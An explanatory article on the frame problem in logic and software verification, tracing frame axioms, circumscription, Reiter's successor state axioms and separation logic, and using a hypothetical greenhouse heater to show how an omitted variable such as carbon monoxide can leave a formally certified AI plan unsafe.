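# The frame problem and certifying what an AI plan leaves unchanged

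## What is the frame problem, and where does it arise in proving an AI plan safe?

The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything it doesn't affect. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, pioneers of logic-based AI, posed it in 1969. It has since become relevant to researchers who want to prove mathematically that an AI system's plan is safe before anyone carries it out. Such a proof has to cover what the plan will leave unchanged as well as what it will achieve.

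### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the difficulty with two everyday actions. Painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Two formulae record this:

- After Paint(x, c), Colour(x, c) holds.
- After Move(x, p), Position(x, p) holds.

Colour and position are *fluents*, properties of the world that can change. In the situation calculus, the formalism that McCarthy and Hayes used, a situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant, and a fluent is a function that has a value in each situation. The two formulae are *effect axioms*, each of which gives a fluent's value after an action.

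Suppose that object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then carries it into the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. The two axioms imply that A is blue just after the painting and that it is in the garden after the move, but not that it is still blue when it gets there. A deductive conclusion has to hold in every possible world that satisfies the axioms, and a world where carrying things outdoors turns them green satisfies both.

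The obvious repair is to add *frame axioms*, formulae which each state that one particular action leaves one particular fluent as it was:

- If Colour(x, c) held before Move(x, p), it still holds afterwards.
- If Position(x, p) held before Paint(x, c), it still holds afterwards.

We can now prove that the object is still blue after it is moved to the garden, but this method requires many frame axioms. With M actions and N fluents, there are M × N action-fluent pairs, and each pair in which the action does not affect the fluent needs its own frame axiom. Most actions leave most fluents unchanged, so the total is close to MN. In the painting example, two of the four pairs need frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, where each action changes three fluents, 300 pairs are effects and the other 99,700 need frame axioms. Anyone who adds another fluent, such as weight, must also check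 it against all 100 actions.

Many of these axioms look absurd. Lormand (1998) notes in *Frame Problem* that a system that reasons only by deduction needs an axiom saying that pressing a lamp's switch does not change who owns the lamp. While proving that one person could telephone another, McCarthy and Hayes also had to add the hypothesis that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book.

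People seem to rely instead on *inertia*, the default assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless there is reason to think something changes it. One such rule could replace thousands of frame axioms. However, a default has to give way when there is an exception, such as the encyclopedia's example of moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its colour as well as its position. Classical logic cannot accommodate this because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a formula never removes a conclusion. Logicians have since found several workable ways to state the rule, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

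Philosophers adopted the term for the wider question of how a thinking creature can tell which of its beliefs to revise after it acts. McCarthy (1985) wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem and find another for the general one. The wider question still bears on safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot can safely assume that everything else has stayed put only once it has found all the changes its action caused, and it can't use the rule of inertia to determine when it has found them all.

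### What a safety proof consists of

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. These approaches have three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines mathematically, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a *certificate*, a checkable proof or bound showing that the plan meets the safety specification relative to the world model.

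The British funding agency ARIA runs a research programme whose thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, was revised in May 2026. In it, programme director Ammann describes one form a specification may take, which is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing. Certificates can take several mathematical forms. They are useful because checking one can be far easier than finding it, so a powerful but untrusted AI system can do the searching while a small program that people trust does the checking.

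A certificate holds only "relative to the world model" because it is a theorem whose premises include the model. If the model is wrong, the theorem is still true, but the real greenhouse, power grid or factory may behave differently. Ammann accepts this, and says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit those carefully.

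Among the components, software verification has advanced considerably. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. World models of physical surroundings are harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes them in its research agenda but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". The British programme first planned to demonstrate its guarantees on real cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has since shifted the main focus of that work to cybersecurity. Ammann attributes the choice to urgent need and unusually strong potential, and still counts physical systems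 among the programme's targets.

### A greenhouse heated to plan

A hypothetical greenhouse shows how the components fit together. Its gas heater has no flue, so the exhaust goes into the air inside, and roof vents exchange that air with the air outside. Workers come in every morning. Each evening an AI system plans when to run the heater and open the vents to keep the crop warm overnight on as little fuel as possible.

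The world model has three variables: temperature, humidity, and the fuel left in the tank. The safety specification sets a minimum temperature and a high maximum humidity. Opening the vents lets heat escape, so the plan that uses the least fuel keeps them shut until morning. The verifier checks each hour in the model, finds that temperature and humidity stay within their limits all night, and certifies the plan. Because the model leaves out carbon monoxide, the certificate does not rule out a dangerous buildup of the gas while the vents are shut.

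The plan is plausible. Alabama Extension, a farm advisory service, reports that some growers seal their ventilators completely at night to save heat. It warns that pollutants then build up quickly and advises against using unvented gas burners for greenhouse vegetables at all.

### Three ways for an effect to go unmentioned

The action description, the safety specification, or the model as a whole can omit an effect of the greenhouse plan, and each omission affects the certificate differently.

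An *unlisted effect* is a change in a variable that is in the model but missing from the description of the action. For example, burning gas produces water vapour, which a heater without a flue releases indoors. UMass Extension's *Problems With Using Unvented Greenhouse Heaters* puts the added moisture at about 22 gallons with propane and 16 with natural gas for a greenhouse of 30 by 100 feet, kept at 60°F through a 12-hour night at 0°F. Suppose the modeller recorded that the heater raises the temperature and uses fuel, but forgot the water. The model would then predict drier air than the greenhouse would have, and the certificate could guarantee a humidity limit that the real greenhouse exceeds. The pot of paint is another example, because colour is in the vocabulary but the description of moving does not mention it.

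An *unconstrained variable* is one that the model includes but the safety specification does not restrict. In the greenhouse, this is fuel. On a very cold night, even the cheapest plan may empty the tank and leave nothing for the next night. The model correctly predicts the empty tank, but the certificate is still valid because the specification sets no minimum fuel level. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the equivalent problem in systems that learn from a reward. A reward function implicitly gives no weight to whatever it leaves out, and a complex environment contains too many things that could break for designers to write a penalty for each.

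An *omitted variable* is a feature of the world that the model does not contain. In the greenhouse, the omitted variable is carbon monoxide. With the vents shut, the burner can use up the available oxygen in two to three hours, according to Alabama Extension. Without enough oxygen, the fuel burns incompletely, which can produce carbon monoxide, as Ohio State University explains in its advice on heaters. The gas has no colour or smell. MSU Extension's *Prevent ethylene and carbon monoxide from occurring in your greenhouse* lists symptoms ranging from headache to unconsciousness and death. The morning shift could walk into the gas even though the temperature and humidity were as certified.

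The frame problem, as posed in 1969, concerned variables that are in the model but that an action's description does not mention. The language could express both colour and position, and the question was how to conclude that colour stays the same when the description of an action leaves it out. Logicians could prove too little, whereas a safety proof that uses a rule of inertia may prove too much, because the rule treats every effect missing from the description as a non-effect. Even Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution, which stays within classical logic, assumes that all the possible causes of a given kind of effect are known. Lormand finds this assumption implausibly bold.

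Many models used in engineering never meet the 1969 problem, because their form settles it. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained a greenhouse controller on a simulated lettuce crop. Their model is a function of the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k), p)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) the control settings, d(k) the weather and p a list of fixed parameters. Each step lasts 30 minutes. The state has four variables, which are the crop's dry weight and the carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity of the indoor air. The function gives each variable a new value at every step, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for whether the temperature stays the same when the controller injects carbon dioxide. If the equation for a variable has no term for some control, that control has no direct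 effect on the variable in the model. The equation looks the same whether the control really has no direct effect or the modeller forgot the term.

In the same model, "safe" covers only carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Liu and colleagues set an allowed range for each, and the controller has to keep the expected total of deviations from those ranges over 40 days within a budget. In simulation it cut violations by 18.65% and raised profit by 2.91% compared with a similar controller that used fixed penalties. The controller is trained, its constraint applies to average behaviour, and it comes with no certificate. Dry weight has no allowed range and enters through the profit, and carbon monoxide is not among the variables. Leaving out carbon monoxide is reasonable in a study of growing lettuce where heating is modelled only as watts per square metre, without a burner, but it would be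 dangerous to assume that "safe" also covers the people who pick the lettuce.

Modellers also keep models small on purpose. In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026) compare a common control model with four state variables to a detailed one with 27. With large, detailed models, planning far enough ahead to capture the crop's growth becomes computationally infeasible. Modellers therefore have to leave some things out to be able to plan at all. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) regard any model of a complex setting as inevitably incomplete.

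All three omissions can end in harm, but the omitted variable is the most serious threat to a safety proof because it is the hardest to find. An auditor can catch an unconstrained variable by checking whether the specification limits each variable on the model's list. A sensor can expose an unlisted effect if its humidity reading differs from the model's prediction. Carbon monoxide, the omitted variable, is not on the list, and the model makes no prediction about it to compare with a measurement.

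Ammann proposes checking incoming observations against the model during operation, which might still reveal indirect signs of a problem in the greenhouse. A burner short of air gives off less heat, and UMass Extension reports that tightly sealed greenhouses freeze up every winter for this reason. The system would detect a temperature too low for the fuel burned, which would be grounds to suspect the heater but not to keep people out of the building.

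Even a careful model of the heater can still omit carbon monoxide. In UMass Extension's combustion formula, one cubic foot of natural gas and ten of air produce eight of nitrogen, one of carbon dioxide and two of water vapour. A modeller who copied it faithfully would add the missing humidity term but not carbon monoxide, because the formula describes complete combustion. The crop would also show little sign of the gas, since plants are 5,000 times less sensitive to carbon monoxide than to ethylene, another exhaust gas, according to Alabama Extension.

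Carbon monoxide is easy to deal with once someone has thought of it. MSU Extension notes that detectors cost a few dollars, and the modeller can add a fourth variable for the gas, with a limit on it. The model would still omit ethylene, which can injure the crop itself at concentrations as low as 0.01 parts per million.

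## How did logicians solve the frame problem, and what does their solution assume?

Between 1971 and 1991, AI researchers proposed several general rules to replace the long list of frame axioms. The best-known solution in classical logic works if the modeller knows everything that can cause each change.

### STRIPS and circumscription

An early rule came from *STRIPS*, in which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described a planning program that keeps a list of currently true facts. Each action specifies which facts to delete and which to add, and the program leaves the rest of the list alone. Moving object A from the house to the garden deletes Position(A, House) and adds Position(A, Garden), but leaves Colour(A, Blue) on the list. McCarthy's notes, *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), sum up the rule as "nothing changes except what is said to change".

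The rule fails when one fact depends on another. Suppose the list contains both on(B, A), meaning that block B rests directly on block A, and above(B, A). Moving B to the table deletes on(B, A), but above(B, A) stays on the list and is now false. The planner could keep only the "on" facts and work out the "above" facts from them. McCarthy doubted that dividing facts this way would work outside the world of blocks. For example, if Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, his wife, car and clothes may or may not have gone with him, depending on whether he moved house or took a trip.

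McCarthy's own rule, *circumscription*, was that nothing changes except what can be shown to change. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, put this into practice by minimising abnormality. The method uses a predicate Ab(f, a, s), which marks fact f as an exception to inertia when action a happens in situation s. If do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s, a single axiom expresses inertia:

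- If f holds in s and Ab(f, a, s) is false, then f holds in do(a, s).

This axiom can't show that anything stays unchanged until something establishes that Ab is false in ordinary cases. Circumscription does this by considering only the minimal models. A model is a complete history that satisfies the axioms, and it is minimal if no other model has the same abnormalities minus one or more. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model. In the painting example, the axioms don't require the colour to be an exception when A moves, so A is still blue in the garden.

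McCarthy hoped the method would also work for a world of many blocks that a robot can move and paint. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that it failed because the theory of that world has minimal models in which the wrong things change. A much simpler example showed why the method fails.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, two researchers at Yale, wrote four axioms about a man and a gun:

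1. The man is alive in the initial situation, S0.
2. After Load, the gun is loaded.
3. If Shoot happens while the gun is loaded, the man is dead afterwards, and his being alive is an exception to inertia.
4. Facts that are not exceptions carry over (the inertia axiom above).

Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man. These actions lead to situations S1, S2 and S3 in turn. The axioms give waiting no effect, so anyone would expect the man to die.

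Working forwards in time gives that answer. Nothing forces an exception during loading or waiting, so in S2 the man is alive and the gun is loaded. Axiom 3 then makes the shot an exception, the only abnormality in this history, and the man is dead in S3.

We can also reason backwards from the end. If the shot is not an exception, the man survives it, so by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded in S2. By axiom 2 it was loaded in S1, so the inertia axiom implies that waiting was an exception for the gun. This history also contains just one abnormality.

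| | After Load (S1) | After Wait (S2) | After Shoot (S3) | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the man's being alive, during Shoot |
| Unexpected history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | the gun's being loaded, during Wait |

Every history must contain at least one abnormality. Without one before the shot, the man would be alive and the gun loaded in S2, and axiom 3 would then imply an abnormality. Each history in the table has only one, so both are minimal. Circumscription supports only the conclusions they share, so it establishes that the man is alive until the shot, but not whether he is alive or dead in S3.

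Minimising change fails here because a death with a known cause and an unloading with no cause count as equally abnormal. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the expected history. Hanks and McDermott replied that this preference can also be wrong, since a gun left for several years may well no longer be loaded. They also objected that the timing preference was now the real theory and the circumscription axiom merely restated it.

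### Working back from a change to its causes

A frame axiom states what an action leaves unchanged, whereas an *explanation closure axiom* lists every action that could have caused a given change. Andrew Haas proposed such axioms in 1987 for a world where one agent does one thing at a time. Schubert named and developed them in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990).

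In one of Schubert's examples, a robot walks across the room while holding an object. The closure axiom is that if the robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down or dropped it. Walking is neither, so the robot is still holding the object when it arrives. This axiom replaces a separate frame axiom for every action that does not loosen the robot's grip, such as walking or painting. Since few actions affect any one fluent, the list of causes is usually short. Program specifications use the same technique to limit what a procedure may change.

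Closure axioms also avoid another error of minimising change. Suppose dropping a fragile object breaks it, and the robot drops an object that may or may not be fragile. Minimising change implies that the object did not break, and so was not fragile. Schubert instead writes an axiom that only dropping breaks things. This correctly leaves open whether the object broke, and if it turns out to be broken, it follows that the robot dropped it.

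### Reiter's successor state axiom

Haas and Schubert wrote their closure axioms by hand. In 1991, Reiter showed how to generate such axioms from the effect axioms and combine everything about a fluent into one formula. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018) clearly explains his method.

For a fluent F, let γ⁺(a, s) stand for the conditions under which doing a in s makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) for the conditions under which it makes F false. The effect axioms for F then take this form:

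1. If γ⁺(a, s), then F holds in do(a, s).
2. If γ⁻(a, s), then F does not hold in do(a, s).

Next come two closure axioms:

3. If F does not hold in s but holds in do(a, s), then γ⁺(a, s).
4. If F holds in s but not in do(a, s), then γ⁻(a, s).

Together these four give the *successor state axiom* for F:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F holds after action a exactly if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make it false.

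The single axiom follows from the four formulas. If F holds after the action but was false before, formula 3 gives γ⁺. If F was true both before and after, γ⁻ must be false, because by formula 2, F would otherwise be false afterwards. Conversely, if γ⁺ is true, F holds afterwards by formula 1. If F held before and γ⁻ is false, F still holds, because by formula 4 it could have stopped holding only if γ⁻ were true. Recovering all four formulas from the axiom also requires assuming that no action makes F both true and false.

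For colour, where painting is the only known cause and an object has one colour at a time, the axiom is:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′ (c′ ≠ c ∧ a = Paint(x, c′)))

An object has colour c after an action if and only if either the action painted it c, or it was already c and the action did not paint it a different colour. After Paint(A, Blue), the red object A is blue. Move(A, Garden) is not a painting action, so A is still blue when it reaches the garden. The axiom covers every action a, so it needs no extra clause for opening a door or for electing a new prime minister of Canada, an example from *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005).

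Brachman and Levesque put the number of frame axioms at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, because a fluent may need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, this gives up to 200,000 frame axioms, roughly twice the 99,700 from counting one for each unaffected pair. Reiter's scheme needs one successor state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action, which states when the action is possible. These come to 1,100 axioms. The scheme also needs axioms stating that actions with different names are different, but a program can generate these from a single pattern. The length of a successor state axiom grows only with the number of actions that affect its fluent, so these axioms stay short.

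Stating non-effects concisely does not make them quick to infer. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the effort of specifying non-effects from the effort of inferring them. With Reiter's axioms, a proof that uses a fact ten actions later must apply an axiom once for each action to show that the fact still holds. Thielscher's fluent calculus instead updates a description of the whole state at once.

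### The completeness assumption

Formulas 3 and 4 do not follow from formulas 1 and 2. The effect axioms alone allow a world where carrying things outdoors turns them green, and only the closure axioms exclude it. The modeller adds them because of the *completeness assumption* that the effect axioms cover every way a fluent can change. Schubert regards his closure axiom about breakage as a domain-specific fact that no general principle could derive from the effect axioms.

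If each of 100 actions changes three fluents, the effect axioms mention at most 300 fluents. Under the completeness assumption, at least 700 of the 1,000 successor state axioms therefore imply that nothing ever changes their fluents.

Thielscher's example is a murder mystery. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, she drinks it, and she dies of poisoning. A witness confirms that he had no chance to poison the tea beforehand. In Thielscher's axioms, a drink becomes poisonous only when someone mixes something poisonous into it, and people can die only from drinking poison, so it follows that the milk was poisoned. The same conclusion would follow even if the nephew had smeared the poison on the rim of the cup.

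The pot of paint causes the same problem for the colour axiom. Suppose A is red and someone moves it into a pot of blue paint. The axiom implies that A is still red, because the action is a Move and not a Paint. But A is now blue, so the axiom is false. The effect axioms are incomplete but still true, since painting an object blue does make it blue. The modeller can add that moving an object into blue paint also makes it blue, but adding this to the old successor state axiom produces a contradiction, with A both blue and not blue. In classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction, including one stating that a plan is safe.

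The modeller has to take the old axiom out and write a new one. Let Colours(a, x, c) mean that a is either Paint(x, c) or a move of x into a pot of paint of colour c. The corrected axiom is:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ Colours(a, x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′ (c′ ≠ c ∧ Colours(a, x, c′)))

Reiter's solution can stay within monotonic logic because any retraction of an axiom happens outside the logic. When someone thinks of another cause, the modeller or a program regenerates the axiom from the longer list of effects. Until then, proofs rely on the old, false axiom.

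Some causes are hard to add because the language cannot express them. Brachman and Levesque note that the basic situation calculus allows no hidden or unnamed events and no simultaneous actions. In this calculus, paint can fade in the sun only if the modeller treats sunlight as an action. McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example assumes that the other person stays at home while the caller looks up a number. Schubert similarly notes that in a world with several agents, the other person may well go out in the meantime.

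### Indirect effects

The successor state axiom for position has the same form as the one for colour. An object is at place p after an action if and only if the action moved it to p, or it was already at p and the action did not move it elsewhere. If a spoon is in a cup and the robot moves the cup from the cupboard to the table, the action is described as moving only the cup, so the axiom wrongly implies that the spoon is still in the cupboard.

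The obvious remedy, adding a *state constraint* (a formula that must be true in every situation), produces a contradiction here. The constraint would be that things in a container are where the container is. No listed action took the spoon out of the cup, so the constraint implies that the spoon is on the table, but the successor state axiom implies that it is in the cupboard. Accounting for indirect effects, such as the spoon moving with the cup, is called the *ramification problem*. Bacchus and colleagues warn that state constraints can contain hidden effect axioms, which make the completeness assumption false. They avoid the problem by assuming that there are no state constraints.

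The modeller can instead build the constraint into the axiom for position, by adding that an object also ends up at p if the action moved a container holding it to p. McIlraith (1997) gives an automatic procedure for this in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*. The procedure works when the modeller can arrange the fluents in layers so that indirect effects pass only from lower layers to higher ones.

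McIlraith's example also shows why making as few changes as possible isn't enough. In a power plant, a constraint states that if the power supply and the pump both work and the pump is on, water enters a tank. An operator turns on the pump. In one minimal model water flows, in another the power supply fails, and in a third the pump breaks. All three satisfy the constraint because a logical "if" doesn't distinguish causes from effects. McIlraith's procedure treats the constraint as running from cause to effect, which leaves only the model where water flows. The spoon example has the same problem, since its constraint would also be satisfied if the spoon dropped out of the cup and stayed in the cupboard.

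Reiter had proposed another solution in 1980, the *frame default*, by which a fact carries over whenever it is consistent to assume that it does. Lifschitz describes how it fell out of favour after the Yale shooting problem, although Hanks and McDermott had tested a different default. By 2001 a program for the Space Shuttle's manoeuvring system used it to check whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts had failed. The program specified only the direct effect of flipping a switch, which was on the switch itself, and derived the other effects from rules about the equipment. Lifschitz notes that explanation closure is harder to extend to actions with indirect effects like these.

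Both methods still depend on someone writing the rule that connects the cup to the spoon. Once the rule is written, not knowing whether the cup is empty does little harm, because the corrected axiom no longer implies that the spoon stays in the cupboard, and any attempt to prove that it does will fail. Not knowing the rule is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds even though its conclusion may be false.

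An action's stated preconditions can also be incomplete. In Brachman and Levesque's axiom, a robot can pick up an object if and only if the robot is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy, and the robot is next to it. The axiom fails if someone has glued the object to the shelf. The difficulty of stating everything that might prevent an action from working is called the *qualification problem*, and McCarthy opens *Circumscription* with it. *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* suggests that the frame problem may be only a small part of the qualification problem. According to the same notes, Hayes thought the frame problem was separate and easier.

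### Axioms that are nearly true

In *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, Juba (2012) thinks it essentially impossible to state every way in which something in the real world could change or fail to change, so that successor state axioms capture "a toy domain at best". Planners that rely on these axioms still produce sensible plans, so Juba proposes treating the axioms as approximations. A formula is (1 − ε)-valid if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε for a situation drawn at random from some distribution. Ordinary axioms are the special case where ε is zero.

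Classical proofs remain usable under this reading, but their errors add up. If a conclusion follows from premises with error rates ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ, it is true with probability at least

1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ)

Suppose the greenhouse proof follows three variables through 12 hourly steps. It then has 36 premises of this kind, and if each has an error rate of at most 0.001, the conclusion holds with a probability of at least 96.4%. With 1,000 variables over the same 12 steps, the proof would have 12,000 premises and their error rates could add up to 12, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Juba also proves that no better general bound exists without further knowledge of the distribution.

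This reading describes physical systems more accurately than treating the axioms as exact, but someone has to justify the value of ε. One could estimate it by checking how often an axiom held in past records. The estimate would apply only to situations like the recorded ones, so records from nights with the vents open would be of little use for a plan that keeps them shut.

Logicians have thus solved the technical problem for a fixed list of fluents whose causes are all known, but logic does not supply that list. McCarthy's notes describe a model of the solar system that predicts the planets' positions for hundreds of thousands of years but would fail if an unknown planet-sized body arrived from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Jerry Fodor's objection that even the premise that most things stay the same depends on a sensible choice of fluents.

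With closure, leaving a fluent out of an action's effect axioms also amounts to claiming that the action does not change it. Brachman and Levesque (2003) explain that nothing would otherwise be known about the fluent after the action.

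## Can a finite statement cover endlessly many non-effects?

Programmers who write formal specifications face the frame problem too. A program's memory can hold billions of values, and a procedure usually changes only a few of them. But because people designed the computer and the programming language, programmers can sometimes prove the kind of general rule about non-effects that the modeller of a greenhouse has to assume.

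### "And nothing else changes"

A procedure's specification usually consists of a *precondition*, which must be true before the procedure runs, and a *postcondition*, which must be true afterwards. In *And nothing else*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993) give examples where such specifications become long, cumbersome and hard to change. They attribute this to having no way to state that a procedure changes nothing else. Reiter had published the successor state axiom two years earlier.

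Consider a procedure Enrol(s, c), which adds student s to course c in a university's database. If a prime marks a value after the procedure has run, the specification might be:

- Precondition: s is not on c, and size(c) < limit(c).
- Postcondition: s is now on c, and size′(c) = size(c) + 1.

On the *loose reading*, an implementation is correct if it makes the postcondition true, whatever else it does. It could enrol the student and delete her grades. It could even replace everyone else on the course with other people, provided the total was right. To exclude this, the specifier would have to add that the grades stay the same, that every other course keeps its students, and so on. These additions are frame axioms again, and anyone who later added a table of library loans to the database would have to revise the specification of every procedure.

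On the *tight reading*, the procedure does what the postcondition requires and nothing else changes. This protects the grades but can forbid too much. Suppose the postcondition mentions only that s is on c, and the database stores each course's size separately. The tight reading forbids changing the size, but the database's consistency rules require the size to match the number of students, so no implementation can satisfy both. The spoon in the moving cup led to the same kind of contradiction.

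A *frame condition* avoids this by listing what the procedure may change. For Enrol, the clause would be "modifies at most roster(c) and size(c)", where roster(c) is the set of students on the course. If M is the set of listed locations, the clause means:

For every location ℓ outside M, value′(ℓ) = value(ℓ).

M has only two members here, but the formula covers the grades, the fees and every other course. If the database later gains a table of library loans, the formula will cover that table without any edits.

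"At most" means that the clause permits changes to the listed locations without requiring them. Only the postcondition restricts what happens to those locations. With the postcondition above, an implementation could still replace the other students on the course, since roster(c) is on the list. To prevent this, the specifier has to give the whole new value, roster′(c) = roster(c) ∪ {s}.

Borgida and colleagues found the problem particularly acute in object-oriented programs, where one type of object can inherit its procedures from another. Suppose a programmer later adds a "lab course", a type of course that also assigns each student a bench. Enrolling a student should now change the bench assignments, but the clause for ordinary courses could not list them because it predates them. The new procedure therefore violates the old clause. A rule that covers variables nobody has thought of yet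 also forbids changes that people will later want. The proof then fails, so the programmer can at least detect the error.

In 1995 the same three authors proposed applying explanation closure to procedures. In *Framing the frame problem*, Meyer (2015) still listed specifying what a program does not change among the "most vexing" open problems in verification. He proposed inferring frame conditions from postconditions so that programmers don't have to write the frame conditions themselves. In a comment on his post, a reader objected that the real difficulty is missing vocabulary, because a specification cannot mention a feature that only a later type of object will have.

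### Separation logic and the frame rule

Frame conditions are harder to use when a program contains pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a memory cell. Suppose a procedure may modify only the cell that x points to. The cell that y points to stays the same if x and y hold different addresses. If they hold the same address, they are *aliases*, and a change made through x is also visible through y. To rule out aliases among 1,000 pointers, a specifier would need 499,500 inequalities, one for each pair.

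Separation logic removes the need for these inequalities. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed it from around 2000, and O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, explains how it works. The basic notation is:

- x ↦ v means that x holds the address of a cell containing v.
- P ∗ R, pronounced "P and separately R", means that the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, where P is true of one part and R is true of the other.
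- emp means that the part of memory in question contains no cells.

The assertion x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 0 can be true only if x and y hold different addresses, because one cell cannot be in both of the parts of memory that ∗ separates. A chain of 1,000 assertions of the form x ↦ 0, joined by ∗, therefore rules out all aliases among their variables.

A specification {P} C {Q} means that if command C starts in memory satisfying P, it touches only that memory and any new cells it allocates, and if it finishes, the memory satisfies Q. Every specification therefore includes a version of the tight reading. A specification needs to describe only the command's *footprint*, the part of memory that the command accesses.

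The *frame rule* extends such a specification to a larger memory:

From {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

Here R is any assertion about separate memory. The rule is named after the frame problem. MPI-SWS's *Basics of separation logic* adds one side condition, that C must not modify any variable that appears in R. This is necessary because ∗ divides the memory cells but not the program's variables.

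Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* has an example with two cells. The command [x] := 2 stores the number 2 in the cell that x points to. Its specification mentions just that cell:

{x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2}

If we take y ↦ 0 as R, the frame rule gives:

{x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 0}

The second cell still contains 0. With an ordinary "and" in place of ∗, this conclusion would be false if x and y were aliases. "x ↦ 0 and y ↦ 0" would then be true of a single cell containing 0, and that cell would contain 2 after the command.

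In the frame rule, R can describe one cell, a million cells, or a linked list of unknown length. Unlike a list of frame axioms, the rule is a single line that quantifies over every R, so a finite statement can cover endlessly many non-effects.

The rule also works for whole procedures. O'Hearn gives the example of deletetree, which frees all the memory that a binary tree occupies. Its specification is {tree(r)} deletetree(r) {emp}, so the procedure starts with exactly the cells of the tree and ends with none. A tree that is not empty consists of three separate pieces:

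root cell ∗ tree(left) ∗ tree(right)

The procedure first calls itself on the left subtree. By its specification, this call turns tree(left) into emp, and the frame rule preserves the root cell and the right subtree, which together serve as R. The second call deletes the right subtree while the frame rule preserves the root cell, which the last step frees. Without the frame rule, the specification of deletetree would need some equivalent of frame axioms to show that deleting the left subtree leaves the right one intact.

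Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg achieve the same end by keeping explicit frame conditions but writing them in terms of regions, which are finite sets of references to objects. Their logic also has a frame rule, under which a command may read the memory that the preserved assertion depends on but not write to it.

### Why the frame rule is sound

The frame rule does not hold for every conceivable command. Hongseok Yang and O'Hearn showed in 2002 that it holds for commands with two properties, which together make a command *local*. Let h and k be two pieces of memory that share no cells. A command runs safely if it never tries to access a cell that is not there.

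1. If C runs safely in h, it also runs safely in h and k together.
2. If C runs safely in h, then whenever it finishes in h and k together, the result is k unchanged plus some memory that C could have produced from h alone.

The frame rule follows from properties 1 and 2. Suppose {P} C {Q} is true and the memory satisfies P ∗ R. The memory then splits into a part h that satisfies P and a part k that satisfies R. C runs safely in h, so by property 1 it runs safely in the whole memory. If C finishes, property 2 implies that k is unchanged, so k still satisfies R. The rest of the memory is something C could have produced from h alone, so it satisfies Q. The whole memory therefore satisfies Q ∗ R.

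A command that sets x to the number of memory cells in use would break the frame rule. In an empty memory, it sets x to 0. If we add y ↦ 0 as R, the frame rule implies that x is still 0, but one cell is now in use, so the command sets x to 1. The command changes nothing in R, but its result depends on how much memory lies outside its footprint, so it lacks property 2.

Load and store commands are local because each one names the cell it works on. Allocating a new cell is local as long as there is always room for one, and O'Hearn's axiom for allocation assumes that it always succeeds. In a real computer, R may take up so much memory that allocation fails. The specifier can allow for this by including failure as a possible outcome in the postcondition.

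The proof of locality replaces the completeness assumption that Reiter's axioms need. A programming language has a fixed set of commands with defined meanings, so Yang and O'Hearn could check that each command leaves the rest of memory unchanged.

The proof concerns the language as defined, and the hardware may not conform to it. On some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row, an effect known as Rowhammer. A command that is local in the language can therefore change other memory on the chip.

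### Non-interference

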